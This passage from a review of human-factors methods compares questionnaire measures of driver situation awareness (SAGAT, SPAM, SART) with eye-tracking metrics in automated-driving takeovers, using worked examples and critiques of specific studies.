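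A later meta-analysis by Bakdash (2021) and five co-authors used a new literature search and included 678 effects from 77 papers. The average correlation between SA and performance was 0.26, with a plausible range for individual effects from −0.15 to 0.60. A correlation of 0.26 means that the two share about 7 per cent of their variation, compared with 21 per cent at 0.46. On this evidence, a SAGAT score predicts performance only weakly, and it is not clearly a better predictor than a SPAM score. Moens and colleagues describe SAGAT as the better predictor, but Endsley herself concluded that the two predict performance equally well.

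Even a genuine correlation between questionnaire scores and task performance may not be due to situation awareness. In *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, de Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018) suggest that people with good general mental abilities may do well on both the questions and the task. They cite a study of 89 people by Francis Durso and colleagues, in which adding SAGAT scores to other psychological tests did not improve predictions of air traffic control performance.

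### Six objections to freezing the scene

De Winter and his co-authors also list six problems with freeze probes to argue for a measure based on eye movements. Endsley has answered some of them, mostly with evidence from long tasks such as flying. The two problems that matter most in a takeover are that a freeze measures awareness at only one moment and that it changes what the driver does next.

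Awareness rises and falls continuously, so a researcher who freezes a 25-minute task three times will miss most of the changes. The usual remedy is to freeze it more often, but a seven-second takeover has room for only one freeze, and Moens and colleagues recommend at least two or three per scenario, three to six minutes apart. A freeze at five seconds might show that a driver knew about the van, but not whether the driver had noticed it at two seconds or only just before the screen went blank. Staggered freezes like those of Gao and colleagues show how awareness develops in a group, but not in one driver during a single takeover.

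Having so few freezes also makes the 94 per cent figure harder to rely on. Endsley found that SAGAT was less sensitive when researchers used only one or two freezes or combined all the answers into a single score. Schwindt and colleagues did both in their main analysis, and most takeover studies would at least have to limit themselves to one or two freezes.

Endsley found no harm to performance or workload in any of the 11 studies that had tested SAGAT for it, whereas SPAM caused harm in 6 of 15. This favours stopping the task completely, as SAGAT does, over asking questions while people work, as SPAM does. However, Bakdash and colleagues object that Endsley treats a nonsignificant result as proof of no effect, which small studies cannot provide. De Winter and colleagues also cite an experiment by McGowan and Banbury in which SAGAT interruptions worsened performance, which is hard to reconcile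 with Endsley's finding of no harm in any study.

In a takeover, the interruption may instead help the driver. *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time* (2021) mentions a study whose researchers decided against SAGAT for this reason. They wanted to study drivers who had lost awareness of the road while the car drove itself, and a pause could have helped them regain it. Studies that test only for harm would miss this benefit. A researcher who wants both a SAGAT score and a realistic takeover can use separate takeovers, but must then assume that the driver was equally aware in both.

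Forgetting is a smaller problem if the researcher asks few questions. In an experiment by Leo Gugerty, which de Winter and colleagues cite, people forgot information about the positions of cars during the 14 seconds they needed to report them. Those 14 seconds are twice as long as the whole takeover in the roadworks example, and the 21 questions in Schwindt and colleagues' study took up to six minutes. Endsley replies that the delay before a question has only a minor effect on scores. Her 2021 analysis also found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time.

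The working-memory finding suggests that people with better memories have no great advantage on SAGAT, but it does not rule out forgetting that affects everyone about equally. Drivers in a takeover may be especially prone to such forgetting because they have known about the traffic for only a few seconds, while a pilot may have been following the same aircraft for minutes. Asking about the adjacent lane first would at least give drivers less time to forget the most important answer.

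Another objection is that people act on information they cannot put into words. An experienced driver changes gear without thinking and may react to a van without being able to report it. Something similar may have happened in the clip experiment where people correctly steered right and then placed no car on their left.

In 1995, Endsley gave three reasons for thinking this is only a small threat to SAGAT: people can retrieve some automatically processed information from long-term memory, multiple-choice answers help them do so, and they memorise more because they expect questions. The last reason is a problem for a takeover study, because a driver who spends part of the seven seconds memorising vehicles is doing a different task.

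SAGAT scores can also mislead because people do not need to remember what they can look up. De Winter and his co-authors describe a planning exercise in which teams communicated by voice alone, by video or through a data link. Scores fell as the equipment became richer, because it held more of the information for the teams. A designer relying on the scores would have chosen voice alone. Similarly, a blind-spot warning light could lower drivers' SAGAT scores while making their merges safer, because blanking the screens also removes the light.

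SPAM avoids this by leaving everything in view, but Endsley argues that people can then check the answer before giving it, which may explain why SPAM scores correlate with workload. They can also put off a question until they are less busy, and by then a takeover may be over. The problem SPAM avoids is less serious in a takeover than in a control room. An operator has time to consult a display, but a driver with seven seconds can make only a few glances, so what the driver already knows matters more.

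The remaining objection is that answering questions in front of a blank screen is too unlike driving to reflect awareness as the driver experienced it. How much this matters depends on what the researcher means by SA. A question on a tablet is enough to find out whether the driver knew about the van. But if SA means the experience of being engaged with the road, no written test can capture it fully, and SART has the same limitation because drivers complete it after the event.

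### How consistent are the scores?

Moens and colleagues weighed this evidence along with that for other methods in a January 2026 *Human Factors* article, drawing on 14 reviews that cover at least 477 studies and 38 tools for measuring SA. They recommend SAGAT as current best practice, with conditions that include asking 10 to 15 queries per freeze, not combining scores across levels, and publishing the questions so that others can judge them. The recommendation is for SA research in general. Researchers had used only 6 of the 38 tools with drivers, compared with 26 with healthcare workers.

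The review found much less evidence that the scores are reliable. One of the 14 reviews looked for evidence of SAGAT's reliability in five studies and found only low-quality evidence, in two of them. None of the reviews reported any evidence of reliability for SPAM or for SART, the most popular self-rating.

One study that included nursing students did report Cronbach's alpha for SAGAT, a statistic that shows how far people who do well on some questions also do well on the others. Alpha usually lies between 0 and 1, and researchers often look for at least 0.7. The study's values ranged from 0.373 to 0.723. Alpha can be low even when the answers are not mostly noise, because a driver can easily know where the van is without knowing the speed limit, or the reverse. But the total score is then a poor summary, which is another reason to analyse the questions separately.

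More measurements per person would help. In the largest study that de Winter and his co-authors cite, also by Gugerty, recall of traffic correlated at 0.44 with avoiding crashes among 190 people in a simple driving simulator. Each person completed at least 84 trials, which averaged out much of the luck in any one answer. A driver who goes through two takeovers with one freeze in each provides far less information.

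Low reliability limits how strongly a questionnaire can correlate with anything else, including eye movements. In standard test theory, the expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Suppose that drivers' knowledge and their gaze truly correlate at 0.5, and that the eye tracker is perfectly reliable. If the SAGAT score has a reliability of 0.723, the expected correlation is about 0.43. If its reliability is 0.373, the expected correlation is about 0.31, which would not be statistically significant in a typical study of 30 drivers.

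## What do eye-movement metrics capture?

An eye tracker records where a driver's eyes point, often 50 or more times a second. It does not interrupt the takeover, and it covers the whole seven seconds instead of a single moment. But as Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues (2021) stress in *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research*, it measures only gaze direction. To infer awareness from gaze, researchers have to assume that people tend to process what they look at.

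The eye-mind hypothesis comes from research on reading, in which Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter proposed in 1980 that readers keep their eyes on a word for as long as they are processing it. There is also a physical reason to expect a link between gaze and processing in driving. Vision is sharp only at the centre of gaze, so a driver has to look at a sign to read it.

The link between where people look and what they notice is probably looser in driving than in reading. A driver can look at a van without taking it in, or notice it without looking directly at it. *Measuring Driver Perception* treats vision as sharpest within 2 degrees of the centre of gaze and objects as commonly recognisable out to 5 degrees. A driver may still notice something large moving much further out. According to the review *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*, people may have information about a place they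 never looked at. Ahlström and colleagues give the example of a driver who glances over one shoulder to check for overtaking traffic. If the driver's eyes land on the guardrail, an analyst coding gaze targets will record the guardrail and miss the check for traffic.

### How soon the driver looks

The simplest metrics are the times from the takeover request to the first glance at the road, a mirror or the hazard. *Driver Take-Over Behaviour Study Based on Gaze Focalization and Vehicle Data* (Araluce, Bergasa and colleagues, 2022) measured some of these times in 20 people in a driving simulator. The car closed in on a slower vehicle, and drivers had 4.5 seconds' notice. In three out of four drives, the driver had been using a phone, reading or talking to a passenger. On average, drivers looked at the simulator's screens after 0.86 seconds, looked at the vehicle ahead after 1.96 seconds and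 braked after 1.97 seconds.

Drivers therefore had their eyes on the scene for about a second before they looked at the hazard. Level 1 awareness could begin to recover only from the first glance at the road. The first glance at the hazard is better evidence of level 1, but its average time was only just before the average time of braking. Some drivers may have spotted the vehicle in peripheral vision or braked because an alarm had sounded.

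Besides awareness, glance times depend on what the driver was doing before the alarm and on how the alarm is designed. A driver who was chatting may already have been facing the road, while one who was reading had to look up first. *Effects of directional takeover request interfaces on drivers' gaze behaviour during transitions*, a meta-analysis, found that warnings that point towards the danger guide drivers' eyes to hazards, but that visual ones also draw more and longer fixations to the warning display itself. A driver may therefore glance at the cones early only because an arrow pointed to them.

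Drivers who never look at a mirror have no first-glance time. If two drivers in ten never look, and the researcher averages the other eight, the group will seem quicker to look than it was.

### Where the gaze goes

Allocation metrics describe how drivers divide their gaze between areas of interest. The researcher either counts the fixations in each area or divides the time spent looking there by the total time. Suppose that, in the seven seconds at the roadworks, the driver looks at the road ahead for 4.9 seconds, at the left mirror for 0.7 and at each of four other areas for 0.35. The shares are 70 per cent for the road, 10 per cent for the mirror and 5 per cent for each of the other areas. Eyes-on-road time is the same calculation with only two areas, the road and everything else.

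The share of time a driver spends looking in the mirror shows that they had an opportunity to see the van, so it mostly concerns level 1. It does not show how they used that time. One glance of 0.7 seconds and three glances of about 0.23 seconds give the same share, but only the three glances would let the driver compare the van's position at different moments. Counting mirror checks as well as timing them helps to distinguish these two patterns.

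Percent road centre, a common variant, measures how concentrated the gaze is. In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues defined the road centre as a region 20 degrees wide and 15 degrees high around the driver's average fixation point, and calculated the percentage of fixations inside it. A driver who stares at the cones and never checks a mirror would score close to 100 per cent.

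Pampel and colleagues had 16 people take back control on a simulated motorway after either 5 or 50 seconds' notice, with or without a game of Tetris beforehand. After 50 seconds' notice, drivers picked up speed sooner as the traffic cleared, which the researchers interpret as a sign of better awareness. But neither the length of notice nor the game significantly affected percent road centre, the horizontal spread of gaze or average fixation length over the first minute of driving.

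The researchers suggest that these metrics may reflect routine steering and speed control, or that the road was too simple to require drivers to search it differently. Their method may also have hidden any difference, because they calculated each value over a 20-second window centered on a given moment. When the handover followed a five-second warning, the first quarter of the window around it fell before the warning, when people in half of the drives were still playing Tetris. Measuring a seven-second takeover requires a much shorter window, which contains fewer fixations and gives noisier results.

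### How widely the gaze spreads

Researchers often summarize how widely a driver scans with horizontal dispersion, the standard deviation of the gaze's left-right position in degrees. It is low when the driver looks only ahead. It rises when the driver checks the side mirrors, but also when the driver looks at a phone on the passenger seat.

Stationary gaze entropy measures how evenly a driver divides gaze between areas. The formula, borrowed from information theory, is

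H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of gaze in one area and Σ means adding up the results for all the areas. The answer is in bits. In the roadworks example, the 70 per cent on the road contributes 0.36 bits (0.70 × 0.515), the 10 per cent in the left mirror contributes 0.33, and the four areas with 5 per cent contribute about 0.22 each. The total is 1.56 bits. Equal shares for all six areas would give 2.58 bits, the maximum for six areas, and a gaze that never left one area would give 0.

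The table compares that driver (A) with three other invented ones. The shares are percentages.

| Driver | Road ahead | Left mirror | Right mirror | Rear-view mirror | Dashboard | Phone | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, checks the mirrors | 70 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.56 |
| B, watches the phone | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 70 | 1.56 |
| C, looks around aimlessly | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 2.58 |
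| D, stares at the cones | 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |

Drivers A and B have identical scores because the formula ignores which area receives which share of the driver's gaze. Driver C has the highest score despite looking at the phone for as long as the road. Driver D has the lowest, and whether that is a bad sign depends on the traffic. For example, staring at the cones may be right if they are two seconds away and the next lane is empty.

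Real drivers show the same ambiguity. In *Stationary gaze entropy predicts lane departure events in sleep-deprived drivers* (2018), Shiferaw, Downey and colleagues had nine people drive an instrumented car around a closed track for up to two hours, once after a normal night and once after a night without sleep. Without sleep, they left their lane almost four times as often. They were also more likely to leave it when their gaze was more widely scattered. Each 1 per cent rise in gaze entropy within a minute of driving went with 7 per cent higher odds of leaving the lane in that minute, after the researchers allowed for sleep loss, driving time and other eye measures.

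Shiferaw and colleagues also report higher average entropy after the sleepless night, but this comparison is less reliable. They give the averages in bits per minute, and the sleepless drives were about a third shorter because most people gave up early. The shorter duration alone could raise the per-minute figure.

Low entropy is just as ambiguous. *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation* cites research in which pilots' entropy fell while they dealt with in-flight emergencies, a sign of more focused scanning. But *Eye-head coordination and dynamic visual scanning as indicators of visuo-cognitive demands* found that entropy also fell in a simulator when drivers saw less because contact lenses blurred their vision.

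Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, recorded 41 drivers in 32 takeovers each. They flagged a driver's gaze as abnormal when its entropy was in the lowest tenth or the highest quarter of that driver's own values for the session. Flagging both extremes avoids equating more scanning with more awareness, but this method always flags about 35 per cent of a driver's session, even if the driver was fully aware throughout.

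Entropy scores also depend on how the researcher divides up the view, so two raw scores are comparable only if they come from the same areas. Sun and colleagues used a grid of nine cells, for which the maximum entropy is 3.17 bits, and divided each score by that maximum to get a value between 0 and 1. The same calculation gives driver A a score of 0.60 (1.56 ÷ 2.58). *Eye Gaze Entropy Reflects Individual Experience in the Context of Driving* used squares of 30 by 30 pixels, which do not correspond to mirrors or any other part of the scene.

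#### The order of glances

Gaze transition entropy measures how unpredictable the next glance is. As *Entropy-Based Effect Evaluation of Delineators in Tunnels on Drivers' Gaze Behavior* sets out, the researcher assigns each fixation to an area, counts the moves from each area to each other one, and turns the counts into probabilities. The formula is

Hₜ = −Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

where p(i) is the share of gaze in area i and p(j|i) is the probability that the next fixation is in area j when the current one is in area i. A driver who strictly alternates between the road and the left mirror has a stationary entropy of 1 bit, because each has half of the gaze, but a transition entropy of 0, because the next glance is certain. If the driver instead chose between the two at random each time, both entropies would be 1 bit.

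An orderly sequence of fixations might indicate a practised routine for gathering information, while a disorderly one might indicate that the driver is searching. But a takeover is too short to estimate the probabilities of moving between areas well. The rested drivers in the study by Shiferaw and colleagues made about 77 fixations a minute, or about nine in seven seconds. Nine fixations give only eight moves, but with six areas there are 36 possible kinds of move to estimate. Pooling several takeovers by the same driver would help, but the result would describe that driver's habits more than awareness in any one takeover.

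Researchers disagree about which level of awareness entropy belongs to. *Quantitative Evaluation of Driver's Situation Awareness in Virtual Driving Through Eye Tracking* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a flight-simulator study that used gaze rate and dwell time to measure level 1 but a form of entropy to measure level 3, on the grounds that it reflected the search for new information. Drivers A and B show the problem with this interpretation, since only one of them is searching the road. It is safer to treat entropy as a description of how a driver scans and to interpret it alongside the shares for each area.

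### How hard the driver is working

Pupil size, blinks and fixation duration reflect effort and alertness more than knowledge. Pupils widen with mental effort and arousal, so researchers compare pupil diameter with a baseline or look for sudden changes. Sun and colleagues flagged moments when the pupil was changing size unusually fast for that driver, more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average rate. However, pupils also respond to light, so they will widen when a driver looks up from a bright phone to a dark road, whether or not the driving takes any thought.

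Blinks are easier to record but vary with tiredness. After a night without sleep, the drivers on the closed track blinked 52 times a minute instead of 39, and each blink lasted 201 milliseconds instead of 180.

Researchers don't agree on which fixation durations indicate good situation awareness. Sun and colleagues treated fixations shorter than a tenth of a second as a sign of unstable vision. Jiang and colleagues gave the highest scores to fixations of about average length, reasoning that a short one may be too brief for understanding and a long one may mean confusion or distraction. A driver who looks at a van for a full second could be working out its speed, which would be part of forming level 2 or 3 awareness, or could be thinking about an unfinished email.

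None of these metrics identifies what the driver knows. De Winter and colleagues argue that systems that detect drowsy or distracted drivers from blinks, eyelid closure or gaze direction alone may capture a driver's general awareness, but cannot capture awareness of the situation if they take no account of it. These metrics are still useful as a warning, because a driver whose eyes keep closing is unlikely to build up much awareness in seven seconds.

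### Comparing the gaze with the scene

The same eye movements can indicate high or low awareness, depending on the surroundings. As de Winter and colleagues point out, a driver whose eyes dart around a crowded junction may be checking everyone who could cross the car's path, while a driver who does this on a road with few hazards is probably distracted. They therefore propose scoring gaze against the surroundings, much as SAGAT scores answers against the true state of the scene.

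In a simple laboratory demonstration of the idea, 86 students watched six dials and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a line. The visual sampling score was the percentage of crossings for which the student looked at the right dial within half a second before or after the crossing. Students pressed the bar in time for 61 per cent of the crossings they looked at and 28 per cent of those they did not. Looking helped but did not guarantee a response, and peripheral vision or lucky timing probably explains some of the responses made without a look.

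Researchers must decide which objects on the road to include in a situation awareness score. Araluce and colleagues used distance from the car to divide objects into required elements, which count double, and desired elements, which count once. Each element scores 0 if the driver has not detected it, 0.5 if the driver has only detected it and 1 if the driver has also comprehended it. The software infers detection and comprehension from the driver's gaze over a period of time. The final score is the driver's total divided by the highest possible total.

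Suppose the cones and the van are required and a car far ahead is desired, so the best possible total is 5 (2 × 2 + 1). A driver who looks carefully at the cones, glimpses the van and misses the distant car gets 3 (2 × 1.5), or 60 per cent. A driver who studies the cones and the distant car but never looks at the van also gets 3 (2 × 1 + 1). Although the score is weighted by relevance, seeing a less important object can still make up for missing a vital one. Using distance to decide importance is also crude, because a van 40 metres behind and gaining matters more than a nearer one that is falling back.

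Scores fell when drivers had been doing something else, and were lowest when they had been using a phone. This shows that the score is sensitive to distraction, but not that a driver who has looked at an object for long enough has "comprehended" it.

A score based on objects also misses checks of empty lanes. A driver who checks the next lane and finds it clear has learned the most important fact about the merge, but gets no credit because the lane contains no object. Ahlström and colleagues avoid this by defining the areas a driver must check for a given manoeuvre, whether or not anything is there, and the stretch of road along which the driver must check each area. For the roadworks, the driver might have to look at the lane ahead and the left mirror, and check the space beside the car, before starting to steer. Drivers can look wherever they like once they have done the necessary checks,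 but the researchers acknowledge that there is no straightforward way to decide how much looking is enough.

A check can also go out of date. The van in the example gains about 5.6 metres every second, so a driver who looks in the mirror two seconds after the request and merges at seven seconds is relying on a position wrong by about 28 metres. A useful score therefore needs a time limit for each object, as the dial experiment had.

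To compute such a score in a real car, the system must track the driver's eyes despite vibration, changing light and sunglasses. Araluce and colleagues used an ordinary camera setup instead of special glasses, but each driver first had to look at a series of targets for 40 seconds to calibrate it. The system also needs data on where other road users are and how fast they are moving, which lanes are open, what the traffic rules require and where the driver intends to go.

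A simulator can supply much of this exactly. Araluce and colleagues' software could identify the kind of object shown at every pixel. A real car may be least able to supply it when it is most needed, because cars often request a takeover when their sensors or software can no longer interpret the road. For example, a car that has failed to recognise the cones cannot check whether the driver has looked at them.

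### Adding driving data for levels 2 and 3

Some researchers accept that gaze mainly reflects level 1 situation awareness and use other data to assess levels 2 and 3. *Method for Inferential Continuous Assessment of Driver's Situational Awareness*, a conference paper by Stojmenova Pečečnik, Kofol and Sodnik, combines gaze with data on how the car moves. Twenty-eight people drove a simulated car with Level 3 automation from a suburb into a city twice, once with a head-up display that highlighted other road users and once without it. Each drive included four takeovers.

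To measure level 1, drivers wore eye-tracking glasses that also filmed the view ahead. The researchers labelled 300 images from the simulator and used them to train an object detector, a program that draws a box around every mirror, vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist in the video. If the gaze point falls inside a box for even a single video frame, the program records the object as seen, whereas Lu and colleagues required a glance of at least 200 milliseconds. The result is the percentage of time the driver spent looking at each type of object.

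For levels 2 and 3, the method uses the percentage of time that the car spends in harsh manoeuvres, along with speeding and collisions.

| Driving data | Sign of poor level 2 | Sign of poor level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up | 1.23 to 2.12 m/s² | above 2.12 m/s² |
| Braking | 1.13 to 2.02 m/s² | above 2.02 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration | 1.64 to 1.87 m/s² | above 1.87 m/s² |
| Other | more than 10 per cent over the speed limit | collisions |

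The reasoning is that a driver who fails to understand the scene has to make sudden corrections, and one who fails to anticipate has to make violent ones. However, the acceleration limits come from research on passenger comfort. A driver who brakes hard to prevent a collision they see coming would therefore get a bad score, while one who never notices the van and glides in front of it would get a good score if the van's driver brakes in time.

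De Winter and colleagues object more generally that measuring awareness by performance is circular, since awareness is supposed to predict performance. A study that used the level 2 and 3 scores to predict smooth takeovers would partly be using smoothness to predict itself. The driving data behind these scores are available only once the driver is in control. Before that, when it would be most useful to know whether the driver is ready, the method provides only the level 1 score.

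With the head-up display, drivers spent less time braking harder than 1.13 m/s² after taking over, and there were no collisions with or without it. Stojmenova Pečečnik and colleagues also report that drivers with the display looked at pedestrians more, both before and after taking control. But the test statistic is positive for the period before and negative for the period after, and elsewhere in the paper a negative sign goes with a decrease, so drivers may have looked at pedestrians less after taking control. The researchers do not combine the measures into an overall score, and they leave a comparison with SAGAT and SART to future work.

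### Does gaze reach beyond level 1?

The argument that eye-movement metrics capture only level 1 of situation awareness, perception, is that drivers collect information by looking, then understand it and anticipate what will happen. Two drivers can look at a van behind them for the same half-second, and one may realise that it is gaining while the other assumes that it will stay behind.

Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure of Situation Awareness*, tested a similar idea with 61 anaesthetists who put a breathing tube into a simulated patient. They compared each anaesthetist's gaze with a prediction of how an ideal observer would divide gaze between the patient, the monitors and other equipment, based on how often the information in each place changed and how much it mattered. During tube insertion, a closer match to the prediction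 was weakly correlated with better answers to level 1 questions (a correlation of 0.255). An expert also judged each anaesthetist's overall awareness from their answers at all three levels. The 16 judged to have good awareness did not match the prediction significantly better than the other 45.

This is only weak evidence against a link with the higher levels. Nearly everyone's gaze matched the ideal to a similar degree during that phase, which left little variation to correlate with other measures. Each anaesthetist also answered only one question at level 2 and one at level 3, and could have noticed some events by hearing them.

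Jiang and colleagues tried to score all three levels of situation awareness from gaze alone, with 14 university volunteers who drove in virtual reality. Their level 1 score multiplies how often the gaze moves to a new object by how long it stays there on average. The number of objects cancels out, so the score is the share of gaze that lands on objects. Their level 3 score measures how much each change in the gaze's direction and speed depends on the previous change. It correlated at 0.61 with how steadily people drove, while both kinds of entropy had correlations close to zero. But the researchers deliberately left out pedestrians and traffic lights, and the task was to hold a speed of 40 km/h. Regular eye movements may well accompany smooth driving without measuring anticipation.

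De Winter and colleagues offer a better argument that gaze can reveal the higher levels, based on what they call hazard precursors, which are signs that something dangerous may be about to happen. In one example, a moped rider is about to pass a parked sports car with a driver inside and its front wheels turned towards the road. Nothing has happened yet, so a person who looks at the wheels probably understands what they mean and expects the car to pull out. Experienced and inexperienced drivers also differ in whether they look at such precursors, as one would expect if the glance depends on knowledge and not just on eyesight.

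At the roadworks, a glance at the mirror straight after seeing the cones suggests that the driver has realised they need to change lanes. A second glance at the same mirror suggests that the driver is trying to judge how fast the van is approaching. Ahlström and colleagues interpret repeated glances at a junction similarly, with drivers looking first to check for traffic and then to judge the gap.

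A single glance can still have other causes. A driver may look at the sports car because it is bright red, or check the mirrors out of habit. A researcher could rule out many of these causes by showing the same car with its wheels turned in some scenes and straight in others. If drivers looked at it more often when the wheels were turned, the car's colour could not explain the difference, and anticipation would be the most likely reason. That would be good evidence about a group of drivers over many scenes, but much weaker evidence about what one driver was thinking in one takeover.

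## How well do questionnaires and eye movements agree in automated driving studies?

Questionnaire scores and eye-movement metrics often change together when researchers alter the takeover, for example by giving drivers longer to look around. There is much less evidence that the individual drivers who answer the most questions correctly also scan the road best. Most researchers who collected both kinds of data compared group averages, and some never compared the two measures at all.

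### What the reviews counted

The broadest comparison, *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness* (2023), covers many kinds of work besides driving. Zhang, Yang and colleagues searched seven databases and found 25 articles on experiments that measured SA directly, with a method such as SAGAT, SPAM or SART, and also recorded physiological data such as eye movements, heart rate or brain activity. The review first appeared online in 2020, before most of the takeover studies described below.

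Four of the ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it found a significant correlation for at least one gaze metric. The same was true of three of the five studies that used SART and one of the two that used another self-rating, the Crew Awareness Rating Scale. The metrics that correlated with SA scores described where people chose to look, such as the number of fixations and the time spent on an area. Blink rate and pupil size did not correlate with the scores.

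These figures are weak evidence that gaze agrees better with self-ratings (60 per cent of studies for SART) than with tests of knowledge (40 per cent for SAGAT), because the two rates would be the same if one SART study had turned out differently.

Counting a study as agreement if at least one metric is significant, as Endsley did for SAGAT studies, makes agreement look more common than it is, because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. The 2025 takeover study by Liang, Kästle and colleagues used 13 gaze metrics. If gaze and awareness were unrelated, the chance that at least one of the 13 would be significant could still be as high as 49 per cent. This method also ignores the direction of the relationship. If long fixations went with high awareness in one study and low awareness in another, both would count as agreement.

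Small samples, by contrast, lower the count by hiding real correlations. If the true correlation is 0.4 and each researcher runs one test on 20 people, about four in ten studies will find a significant result. If there is no correlation but each researcher runs ten independent tests, about four in ten will still find at least one significant result. The SAGAT count is therefore about as consistent with a moderate correlation between gaze and knowledge as with none.

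According to Grundgeiger and colleagues, the review contains 16 papers with both gaze metrics and situation awareness scores, but only a few of them specifically addressed the association between the two.

A 2024 review of 41 reports on drivers is more positive, concluding that drivers who spread their gaze more widely have better SA. It reports that 89 per cent of researchers who used at least three common gaze metrics found eye tracking to be an objective indicator of SA, but it does not state which measure of SA they compared the metrics with. The review included only studies that used eye tracking to assess drivers' SA, but did not require them to use a questionnaire too. Some of the studies may therefore have treated looking at the road as awareness, in which case gaze metrics and SA would agree by definition.

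The review's conclusion about widely spread gaze also rests largely on one experiment, reported in *Using eye-tracking to investigate the effects of pre-takeover visual engagement* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2021). Thirty people rode in a simulated Level 3 car and did three tasks before takeover requests: searching a screen for a target among similar shapes, monitoring, and detecting signals away from the centre of their view. The researchers recorded both gaze and SAGAT scores after the request, so the two measures at least come from the same part of the drive.

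People who looked at the driving scene for longer, and who spread their gaze more widely, had better overall SA. Gaze-location metrics were also the most promising for distinguishing tasks that led to significantly different SAGAT scores. But the tasks themselves could have produced much of this agreement. A person who is searching a screen when the alarm sounds starts looking at the road later, and so has less viewing time and less knowledge. Viewing time and knowledge would then be associated across the experiment even if, among people who had done the same task, those who looked longer knew no more than the rest.

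### Do the measures agree about conditions or about drivers?

The invented example below shows how this can happen. Four drivers each go through two takeovers, one with three seconds to look around and one with ten.

| Driver | Mirror glances in 3 s | SAGAT score after 3 s | Mirror glances in 10 s | SAGAT score after 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30% | 5 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 30% | 7 | 60% |
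| C | 1 | 50% | 5 | 80% |
| D | 3 | 50% | 7 | 80% |

With more time, drivers' average number of glances rises from 2 to 6 and their average score from 40 to 70 per cent. Across all eight takeovers, glances and scores correlate at 0.74, but within either time limit the correlation is exactly zero. Driver B checks the mirrors more often than driver A but knows no more, and driver C knows more than driver A despite checking them equally rarely.

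A carmaker could learn from either measure that drivers need more than three seconds. But among drivers given the same amount of time, a system that used mirror glances to identify the least aware driver would do no better than chance.

*Understanding drivers' situation awareness in highly automated driving* (2025) reports an experiment that used SAGAT, SART and eye tracking. Its 39 participants viewed traffic in a laboratory for three seconds, ten seconds or as long as they felt they needed. The traffic was light or heavy, on an urban road or a highway.

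All three measures differed between the shortest time and the longer ones. SART scores were significantly lower at three seconds than in the other two conditions, and SAGAT scores were highest at ten seconds. People looked mostly through the windshield when time was short but at other areas when they had longer.

The two questionnaires gave different results for the condition in which participants chose their own viewing time. These participants took 10 to 13 seconds on average, with the longest times in heavy urban traffic. Although they looked for at least as long as people in the ten-second condition, their SAGAT scores were lower. Their SART scores did not differ significantly, so they seem to have felt about as aware while knowing less. A few slow participants may have raised the average viewing time while others stopped too early. People may also search harder when they know time is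 limited.

The change in gaze is partly due to drivers having time for more fixations. Shiferaw and colleagues recorded 77 fixations a minute in rested drivers, which is about four in three seconds and 13 in ten. Four fixations cannot cover the road, three mirrors and the dashboard, so gaze will reach more areas as time increases whether or not the driver takes in what is there. Correlating gaze with SAGAT scores separately for each time limit would remove this effect.

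Questionnaires and eye movements can also refer to different moments. In *Impact of the driver's visual engagement on situation awareness and takeover quality*, a simulator experiment, drivers alternated between another task and watching the road before an urgent takeover request. Those who had watched the road just before the request had perceived some of the scene, but this only partly made up for not having a well-developed understanding of it. Those still doing the task when the request came kept looking back at its screen and neglected the mirrors.

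These results agree in direction, but the SA score measures what the driver knew at the moment of the takeover request, before the behavior recorded in the gaze data. The two measures can therefore differ without contradiction, as when a driver who knew almost nothing at the request then checked every mirror and so had a low SA score but good gaze metrics.

### A near-perfect correlation from five averages

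The strongest agreement in a takeover study comes from Ding, Murzello and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Drivers' Stationary Gaze Entropy and Situation Awareness*. Forty-eight drivers each went through eight simulated scenarios in which the car drove itself, at 90 km/h on highways and 30 km/h on city streets, until it issued a takeover request. A few seconds later, the driver met a hazard, such as a stopped vehicle, a collision or debris on the road.

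After each scenario, the driver answered two SAGAT questions. Each answer earned 0, 0.5 or 1 point, so there were five possible totals from 0 to 2. The researchers also calculated stationary gaze entropy over six areas: the three mirrors, the centre of the road, the dashboard and everything else. They calculated it separately for the ten seconds before the takeover request, the time from the request until the driver perceived the hazard, and the time from then to the end of the scenario.

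In the last period, entropy explained 94.9 per cent of the variance in SAGAT scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.97. If that held for individual drivers, an eye tracker in the car could almost replace the questionnaire.

But the regression Ding and colleagues report used only five data points. Its test statistic is F(1, 3) = 55.31, and for a straight line the second number in the brackets is the number of points minus two. With 48 drivers and eight scenarios each, a regression on single trials could have had 384 points. The five points must be the five possible SAGAT scores, each paired with the average entropy of the trials with that score. Averaging hides nearly all the variation between drivers and between trials, so the averages can lie close to a line even when individual values are widely scattered.

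The published coefficients show how little the averages differed. The fitted line is

SAGAT score = −19.66 + 20.23 × entropy

A score of 0 therefore corresponds to 0.97 bits (19.66 ÷ 20.23) and a score of 2 to 1.07 bits (21.66 ÷ 20.23). Drivers who got everything wrong differed from those who got everything right by only 0.1 bits, on a scale that runs from 0 to 2.58 bits for six areas.

The difference between 0.97 and 1.07 bits of entropy reflects a tiny change in where a driver looks. If a driver looks mostly at the road and divides the rest of the time equally among the other five areas, 0.97 bits means about 85 per cent of gaze is on the road, and 1.07 bits means about 83 per cent. Over ten seconds, the difference is about 0.2 seconds, the shortest mirror glance that Lu and colleagues counted in their clip experiment.

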